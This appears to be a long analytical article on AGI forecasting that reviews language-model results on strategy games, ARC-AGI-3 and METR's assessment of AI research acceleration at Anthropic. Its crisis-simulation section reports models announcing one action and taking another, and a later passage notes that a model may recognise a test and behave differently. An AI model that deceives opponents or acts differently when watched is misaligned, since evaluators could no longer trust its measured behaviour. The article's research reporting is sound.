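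One of the hardest games uses a deck of eight cards, made up of a ten, jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, puts three in the pot and receives three cards. Certain hands let a player peek at one of the opponent's cards. Between two rounds of betting, both players can peek again, with a 50 per cent risk of having to pay a chip, and both draw another card. If either then holds a pair, both players choose Press, Hold or Bluff at the same time. If one of the players, Alice, holds a king, the two may also swap cards. The highest total wins, but each king subtracts three points and a pair of jacks adds three.

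The researchers describe every game with five measures, which they calculate by simulating play between simple programs.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can meet |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between moves depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds |
| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison changes with the opponent |
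| Private information | How much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when planning |
| Precision | How much a slightly wrong choice costs |

Temporal contingency reflects luck with unseen cards as well as planning. A game whose only move is a bet on a hidden coin toss would get the maximum score, although there is nothing to plan.

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. Each match was one deal. A model received the rulebook, the information its seat was entitled to, and a list of legal moves. It had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who its opponent was. Matches were played in pairs, and the models swapped seats for the second match, which evened out any advantage of position. In total they played 40,412 matches.

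The table gives each model's strength in chips per game, relative to the average of the 12, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. A win of three chips counts as a margin of six because the opponent loses three.

| Model | Tested | All 50 games | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | +1.52 (0.95 to 2.09) |
| GPT-5.4 | April–May | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +1.22 (0.88 to 1.57) |
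| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.74 (−0.23 to 1.55) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April–May | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +1.28 (0.96 to 1.59) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–May | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | +0.72 (0.28 to 1.20) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | +1.10 (0.58 to 1.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April–May | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | +0.11 (−0.23 to 0.45) |
| Gemma 4 31B | April–May | +0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | −0.26 (−0.61 to 0.07) |
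| DeepSeek V3.1 | April–May | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | −0.10 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | April–May | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | −1.07 (−1.41 to −0.74) |
| Qwen 3.5 | April–May | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −1.22 (−1.62 to −0.83) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–May | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −4.05 (−4.46 to −3.61) |

Newer generations of models are clearly better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by a margin far too large to be due to chance. Progress during 2026 is much harder to see. The September models played only three to five opponents each, so their uncertainty intervals are wide, and GPT-6 Astra's overlaps GPT-5.4's. Easy games also make the top models harder to tell apart. On the easiest third of games, Astra scored slightly below the average of the 12 models, while on the eight hardest it had the highest estimate, though not by a reliable margin.

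The gap between the best and worst models widens from 3.3 chips on all 50 games to 5.6 on the eight hardest. Some of this widening was built in, because the researchers' formula for difficulty gives more weight to the measures that separate models. Choosing the eight games by temporal contingency alone avoids this problem and still gives a gap of 5.2. Higher stakes explain more of the widening. When Shadarevian and colleagues adjusted for how many chips usually change hands in each game, the gap grew by a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.7, and by only 1.12 with the strictest adjustment.

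Overall strength does not fully predict how a model will do in a particular game. Performance differences specific to one model and one game vary about a third as much as overall strength varies between models. Gemma 4, for example, does better when private information matters more. Llama 3.3's results were by far the most erratic, jumping between very similar games, while those of the best models from the spring were much steadier.

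The skill also carries over to games without betting. The researchers used the same software to make three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation, and ten models finished in almost the same order as in the betting games (a rank correlation of 0.95). The betting games still predicted the new results well (a correlation of 0.90) after the researchers controlled for LMArena, a leaderboard of general ability based on people's preferences between answers. This suggests that the match isn't only due to better models being better at everything, but with ten models the second correlation is imprecise, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.

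### Perfect play in the smaller games

For 27 of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues could also calculate an exact equilibrium, which gives an absolute standard, whereas a leaderboard only ranks models against each other. Ten models played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategy. The top five roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal (interval: a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28), while the bottom three lost an average of 0.88.

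The researchers also checked individual moves. Among the leading models, 98 per cent of moves in the easiest third of the games were as good as any alternative against a perfect opponent, and 93 per cent were in the hardest third. For the weakest models, the figure fell from 89 to 69 per cent. Astra stayed above 98 per cent in every third, but its result for the hardest third is based on only two of the 16 games, because the others were too large to solve.

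Breaking even against a perfect opponent is also an easier test than it sounds, because a predictable player can pass it. When Alice stopped bluffing in Kuhn poker, her result against the equilibrium got no worse, yet an observant Bob could double her losses. Language models, too, seldom mix their moves at random as an equilibrium requires, and the strongest nearly always gives the same answer in the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent who exploited this would gain only 0.06 chips per deal from the leading models. Their calculation assumes that the models' other moves follow the equilibrium, so a persistent opponent might gain more.

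### Longer thinking, and thinking about the opponent

Extra computation per answer improves models' mathematics a great deal, but there is weaker evidence that it improves their strategic play. Four model families played identical deals against the same opponents with low and high thinking budgets. Every family won more chips with the high budget, but the gain ranged from 0.06 chips a game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only the largest gain was statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a moderate benefit, since it made only 260 comparisons across the four families. Models that already play the simpler games almost perfectly also have little to gain there from longer thought.

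The content of models' reasoning also seems to matter. Another language model scored the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves for planning ahead, using private information and modelling the opponent. Higher winnings were associated with more planning in games that score high on temporal contingency, and with more attention to private information in games where such information is valuable. Reasoning more about the opponent had no comparable association with winnings in the games where the opponent matters most. These are correlations, but judges from three model families produced the same pattern.

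A separate experiment shows that models can use knowledge of an opponent. Three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and a program played them against language models. Telling the language models what strategy they faced raised their margin by 0.72 chips a game. In five games, the researchers could calculate the best possible reply, so they scored play on a scale from 0 per cent for the worst reply to 100 per cent for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 81 per cent when it did not know the strategy and played essentially the best reply when it did. Llama 3.3 scored 53 per cent either way.

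So the leading models can exploit an opponent they understand, but the main tournament gave them almost no chance to understand one, because a single deal reveals only a few moves. At a typical decision, even a player who knew which of the simulated opponents it faced would have gained no more than 5 per cent of a deal's usual swing in chips. The finding that reasoning about opponents "does not yet pay off" therefore applies mainly to short games against unfamiliar opponents.

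Ataraxos did not study its opponent either, and it beat the best player in the world. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against anyone, so a player can do very well without working out how the opponent plays. Negotiations and games with several players offer no such guarantee, so a model that cannot work out what the others want has no safe strategy to fall back on.

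### Why other contests give different results

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in both chess and Werewolf on Kaggle Game Arena, a public site where models compete with each other. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The chess ratings had risen sharply since the Gemini 2.5 generation. In Werewolf, a conversation game in which villagers try to identify hidden killers, the leading models detected when a player's votes did not match the player's public claims. The site also added two-player Texas hold'em that month.

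In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found much weaker play. They tested 13 language models in over 800 games, and none could beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays at the level of a human amateur. Some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

The two chess results can both be true. Game Arena rates models against one another, and the best model in a weak field may still lose to a club player. The age of the models also matters. Liu and colleagues presented their work in July 2026, and conference papers usually describe models that are many months old by the time the papers appear.

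The test's rules probably explain why some models lost to an opponent that moves at random, since such an opponent will almost never deliver checkmate. Those models most likely lost by making illegal moves or losing track of the board. Liu and colleagues count playing legal moves and tracking the board among the skills their test demands. When Shadarevian and colleagues gave models a list of legal moves at every turn, no model needed more than 0.33 per cent of its moves replaced. Remembering the position is a useful skill to measure, but a low score on a test that requires it doesn't show that a model reasons badly about opponents. Practice also helps a good deal, as a small open model came close to much larger reasoning models after Liu and colleagues trained it on chess.

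Broken rules distorted results even more in a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, which *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes. The 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among several battlefields;
- a repeated prisoner's dilemma for three players, who can talk before each decides whether to co-operate or betray the others;
- Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue to guide a teammate to the right words on a board;
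- Secret Mafia, which closely resembles Werewolf.

In Secret Mafia, a few agents made so many errors that others could rank highly by surviving those mistakes rather than by being good at deception or detection. Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma gave cleaner rankings. The best entries relied on software that structured the model's decisions, and one division allowed only small open models. The contest therefore tested what teams could build around a model in 2025 more than what a leading model can do alone.

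*Poker Arena* gave seven leading models more opportunity to learn about each other by having them play 50 sessions of 1,000 hands, with memory within and between sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most money and finished first in 14 sessions, about twice as many as expected if every model were equally likely to win. Yet it ranked only fifth on the average of nine measures of poker skill, such as choosing the size of a bet. Either it was somewhat lucky or the measures miss much of what wins money. Lasting memory helped some models and hurt others, so a model given a record of its opponents will not necessarily use it well.

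Companies might improve models' strategic reasoning by training them on games. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) changed the training algorithm so that a model accounts for how the other player will adapt to it. They trained two fairly small models on a co-operative guessing game and a competitive word game. Both models then did better on strategic tasks outside their training, and improved more than with standard reinforcement learning. Whether the method would add much to the largest models is unknown.

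### Comparisons with people

None of these five contests set a language model against a strong human player. Maia-1100 stands in for an amateur, and the famous players at Game Arena's February events, including the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, were commentators. Cicero played people, but it relied on a planning program built for Diplomacy. All the clear victories over champions were by programs designed for one game.

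The results against exact equilibria are a partial substitute. In the smaller generated games, no human could have done noticeably better than the leading models against the same perfect opponent. But people don't play equilibrium strategies. They look for habits in their opponent's play, and they can find one in a model that always answers the same way in the same situation. Niemeijer had three weeks to search for a weakness in a program that deliberately randomises its moves. A long match between a poker professional and a leading language model, with money at stake and time to study earlier hands, would test strategic reasoning much better than another tournament of single deals.

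## Whether gains in strategic reasoning should move an AGI forecast

A win at a difficult game should move an AGI forecast earlier only if the skill carries over to situations outside the game, the win is more likely when AGI is near than when it is far away, and the forecaster has not already counted the same progress. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the Kaggle Game Arena, argues that such wins are a sign of progress towards AGI because planning, adapting and reasoning under pressure in a game resemble the thinking that hard problems in science and business require.

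### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if AGI is near ÷ chance of the result if AGI is far)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. A language model then does something that had a probability of 0.9 if AGI arrives by then and 0.6 if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 1.5, gives new odds of 0.64, or a probability of about 39 per cent. The table applies the same rule to other results, using invented probabilities.

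| Result | Chance if near | Chance if far | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something equally likely either way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 30% |
| A single-game program beats a champion | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 31% |
| A general model plays unfamiliar games well | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| A general model plays unfamiliar games badly | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% |

Ataraxos, the Stratego program, belongs in the second row. It learned by playing against itself in a fast simulator, a method that doesn't depend on how close anyone is to AGI. A general model that reads new rules and plays well is better evidence, because nobody built it for that game. But a model could play new card games well and still be unable to learn a job over several months, so the probability of seeing this result if AGI is far off can't be very low.

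The bottom row shows that failure would be more informative than success. Under most definitions, AGI has to be able to reason about other people, so a model that couldn't do this at all would be a long way from AGI, while success would only remove one reason to expect a long wait.

### Counting the same progress twice

Models that are better at mathematics and programming also tend to be better at games, so a forecaster who has moved to an earlier date because of METR's time horizons or Epoch's index has already counted some of the strategic progress.

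Suppose the forecaster raised the probability that AGI is near from 30 to 39 per cent after seeing GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's index, then learned that Astra also plays unfamiliar betting games well. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 again would give 49 per cent, but it would count one improvement twice. The second update should use the probability that a model already known to have Astra's index score would play well. If that probability is 0.95 when AGI is near and 0.9 when it is far, the forecast rises only from 39 to 40 per cent.

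Strategic skill seems partly separate from whatever makes people prefer a chatbot's answers. Shadarevian and colleagues found that a model's results on GENSTRAT, their set of generated betting games, predict its strength in other games even after controlling for its LMArena score. But LMArena is a weak control, because a forecaster is more likely to have used Epoch's index or METR's horizons, which may already capture more of the same skill. The comparison also covers ten models at about the same time. It shows which of them plays better, but not whether strategic ability is growing faster than general ability, or whether the models could do a negotiator's job.

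GENSTRAT also showed little growth in 2026, with GPT-5.4 and Astra almost level. But on another test of unfamiliar games, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

### Games without instructions

That other test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded the organisation to measure what AI still lacks compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, which it calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to work out the rules and guess the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach it.

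The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge from books is little help. They use basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and things that pursue goals. Twenty-five games are public. The official scores come from 55 others that the foundation keeps private, and these are harder for both people and AI.

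Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. So its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans reliably score above 90 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low human figure, but the scoring method makes a score near that plausible.

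A player earns points for efficiency as well as for finishing. For each completed level, the score is the square of a ratio:

level score = (actions the human needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

"The human" is roughly the median of the testers who completed the level. If that person needed 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent on that level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An AI that completes only the first three, with twice the human's actions on each, scores 0.25 × 6 ÷ 15, or 10 per cent. A level score can slightly exceed 100 per cent, but a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. To save money, the foundation stops an AI after five times the human number of actions.

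This formula exaggerates sudden progress. When a model goes from needing four times as many actions as a person to needing the same number, its level score rises from 6 to 100 per cent.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

The table shows scores on the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models.

| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
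| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The Opus 4.6 score comes from an April revision. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25 per cent for Opus 4.6 and the highest score, 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 28 October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) was still reporting Astra's September results.

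The 99.9 per cent comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. According to OpenAI, the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

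The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3 with Opus 5's 30.2. The comparison is unsound because Opus 5's score comes from the harder private games. The article also reports that Chollet objects to harnesses designed for this benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. Early tests support his objection. With a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored zero with or without the harness.

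When Astra came out on 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with and without OpenAI's memory features. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the version with these features the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

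Extra reasoning effort made little difference when Astra's memory was intact. Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need to explore far more than people do.

Each harness suits a different comparison. Sol's 7.8 per cent should be compared with 62.7 per cent, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out after admitting that TNW's earlier coverage had used 99.9. The Provider Adapter seems more relevant to a forecast of what AI can do in use, because any developer can switch on the same features and because people did not have to forget their reasoning after every move.

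### Whether the score shows AGI

TNW reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9 per cent score. The ARC Prize foundation disagrees. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", although Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a statement on OpenAI's launch page that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people learn to do, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

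Other results support the foundation. Astra initially scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance. Those tasks are more relevant to OpenAI's claim than puzzles are, because its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

Astra would also cost too much to meet the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, which allows up to five times the cost of a person. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they solved, so Astra cost roughly 19 times as much as a successful person. If the cost of a fixed ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch estimates, Astra's performance would come within the panel's limit in seven to ten months.

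A more serious concern is that companies may have trained their models for this kind of puzzle. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the codes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar puzzles, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

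Such training would make a high score likely even if AGI were far off. If the chance of a high score were 0.95 when AGI is near and 0.8 when it is far, the forecaster who gave a 30 per cent chance that AGI is near should raise it to 34 per cent. Anyone who took the March scores as a reason to expect a long wait should revise their forecast more, since that reason no longer holds.

ARC-AGI-3 is also only partly a test of strategic reasoning. It requires planning far ahead and learning quickly, and some games have guards or patrols to avoid, but these follow fixed rules, and no opponent tries to guess what the player believes. This probably helps explain why GPT-5.4 did very badly at games whose rules it had to discover, even though it was nearly as good as Astra at betting games whose rules it had been given.

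### Simulated crises and markets

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested models against opponents that try to outguess them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each of the others six times, in different crises, and itself once.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the software replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that side knew it was an accident.

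| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

The models took their opponents into account. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, Claude usually went further than it had said. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a sharp escalation and then did little. Gemini then predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 chose a wide nuclear campaign, which a random accident turned into all-out war.

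Payne reads this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. But a model that took bigger risks only because the deadline was near could have made the same moves, and the set-up invited deception by having models announce one thing and choose another. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing, which would be a serious weakness in a human negotiator.

The results give a forecaster little to extrapolate from. They cover one generation of models and no human players, and the ranking depends on whether there is a deadline. All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in games with a deadline, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if deadlines made no difference. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate their effects. An earlier study he cites, by Lamparth and colleagues, did compare language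 models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behaviour depended strongly on how the researchers described the scenario.

Business has an easily measured standard of success, profit, which war games lack. Shadarevian and colleagues mention experiments in which Anthropic had its Claude models run a small shop and trade in a marketplace, and research by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which models that set prices behaved like a cartel. GENSTRAT's own market and negotiation games were short. A business that runs for months is a better test of strategy, because suppliers and competitors adapt and a bad early decision keeps costing money. But profit also depends on bookkeeping and memory, so we couldn't tell from a rise in profit which of the three had improved. In any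 simulation, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use, which makes its scores harder to interpret.

### Where a forecast has room for strategy

Few of the forecasts described so far treat strategic reasoning as a separate factor. METR's time horizons leave it out almost entirely, and Epoch's index reflects improvements in it only to the extent that its benchmarks detect them. Surveys and Metaculus record a date or a probability, so nobody can tell how much progress in poker or diplomacy influenced the forecast. The AI Futures Project's model includes research taste, but this is the ability to choose promising experiments, which is a different skill from anticipating a rival.

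How much gains in strategic reasoning should move a forecast depends on the milestone. Such gains should barely change the forecast date of an Automated Coder, which needs little strategic reasoning. AGI as the LEAP panel defines it needs much more, so a forecaster who starts from METR's software trend has to add time for work such as negotiation. Evidence of better strategic reasoning can reduce the time added.

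A gain in strategic reasoning may not change the forecast date, because AI meets the LEAP definition only once it has mastered all the required abilities. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to match professionals at software in 2028, at strategic work in 2031 and at learning on the job in 2033. If new evidence brings strategic work forward to 2029, the forecast for AGI stays at 2033. If the forecaster had instead expected strategic work to come last, in 2035, the same two-year gain would move the AGI forecast from 2035 to 2033. A forecaster who doesn't know which ability will come last should move the date by between zero and two years.

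## Evidence from inside AI laboratories

Skill at AI research affects a forecast differently from other skills because it can make every other ability arrive sooner. If AI helps its makers improve the next model faster, extrapolating from past models gives dates that are too late. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate.

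A milestone that is four years away at the old rate of progress is two years away if that rate has permanently doubled. But a trend measured from 2024 to 2026 already includes some of the speedup from AI in those years, so a forecaster who adds the full speedup would count part of it twice.

### Why a tenfold speed-up does not make progress ten times faster

Researchers use "uplift" for the factor by which AI raises people's output or speed. An individual's uplift is usually larger than their company's.

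Suppose a research project takes 20 days. The researcher spends ten of them writing code, and ten waiting for a training run, reading the results and deciding what to try next. AI then makes the coding ten times faster, so it takes one day. The project now takes 11 days instead of 20, which is about 1.8 times as fast. The general formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/f)

Here *s* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *f* is how much faster that part becomes.

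| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Even instant coding would only double the pace of the 20-day project, because the ten days of waiting and deciding would remain. To speed it up much more, AI would have to make some of the decisions or reduce the need for training runs.

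The formula wrongly assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

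If coding had taken half of everyone's time, and each project still needed the same amount of code, instant coding would have doubled the number of projects and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that staff now use more code per project because it is easy to produce, or that AI writes longer code. The extra experiments have some value, but probably less on average than those people already thought worth two days of effort.

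### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November 2026, the public knew about AI's contribution to AI research mainly from the companies' own statements. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first detailed outside account. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees.

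Anthropic let METR study benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of its training methods, its use of computing power, staff numbers, the code its teams produced and spending on AI agents. It refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR's main public evidence is that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the central estimate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

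Unreleased models affect this estimate. The Indian Express lists three, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated such models by when most employees could use them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, says that Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Someone who follows only public releases would therefore see the change late and might underestimate it.

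METR combined the index with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some of them had changed their minds. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research usually has diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on computing power.

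METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute could still have grown at a steady rate. A company that triples its compute every year adds more chips each year than the last, but its growth rate is constant, which can't by itself explain why progress sped up.

The team also looked for obstacles that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms. It found no evidence of a serious one. But its view changed several times as more information arrived, so it has little confidence in that finding.

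### How reliable the doubling is

Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how to build the index. When METR varied its assumption about the difficulty of the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

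The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would favour 1.4 and the second 1.9.

A slow period before October 2025 could have the same effect. Suppose that Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the company's normal rate was 13.5 points a year, the real speedup would be only 1.4 times. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The frontier of Epoch's public index rose about 14 points a year up to September 2026, and its rate did not double, so part of Anthropic's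 speedup could be the company catching up with the frontier.

The newest unreleased models make a lasting increase in the pace of progress more plausible than a single jump. A single jump would bring a distant arrival date for human-level AI forward much less than a lasting increase would.

Revenue offers a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but combined revenue can grow faster each year even when no single company's growth speeds up. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company earns 10 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and multiplies it by ten. Their total goes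 from 11 to 40 to 190, so its growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.75-fold although each company's growth rate stays the same.

All of METR's figures concern tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to less well-defined work, which makes up much of what AGI would have to do. The benchmarks in Anthropic's index are also increasingly saturated. But METR says it might also have underestimated the change, because some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

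Readers can't check the most important evidence for themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose these removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

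METR has some independence from Anthropic, since it is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access if it criticises a company's redactions. None of this gives much reason to think the doubling is invented, but it does mean that the public figures support "faster than before" much better than "twice as fast".

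### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and calls the number very uncertain. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the additional 1.0, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. That happens to match the overall speedup in the 20-day project, in which half the work became ten times faster. If progress is really only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same 80 per cent means that AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.24 times its old level. If progress is 3 times as fast, the figure is 2.6.

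METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If AI's share of the acceleration has since grown to 80 per cent, then either the total acceleration has kept increasing or the other causes have faded. A single growth rate for the whole period since October 2025 doesn't show which happened. The two would lead to different forecasts, because only the first means that the feedback from AI to AI research is already getting stronger.

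One of the people METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Their disagreement is understandable, because a new researcher working with an AI assistant may produce a result that neither would have produced alone, and dividing the credit between them requires further assumptions.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, people who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

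The 12-fold figure is consistent with the twofold one, because a 12-fold speed-up of just over half the work doubles the overall pace under the formula above. If AI affects exactly half the work, going from a sixfold to a 12-fold speed-up of that half raises the overall speed-up only from 1.7 to 1.85. The polls may therefore exaggerate personal productivity, or it may have little effect on the parts of the process that determine how fast the models improve. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence.

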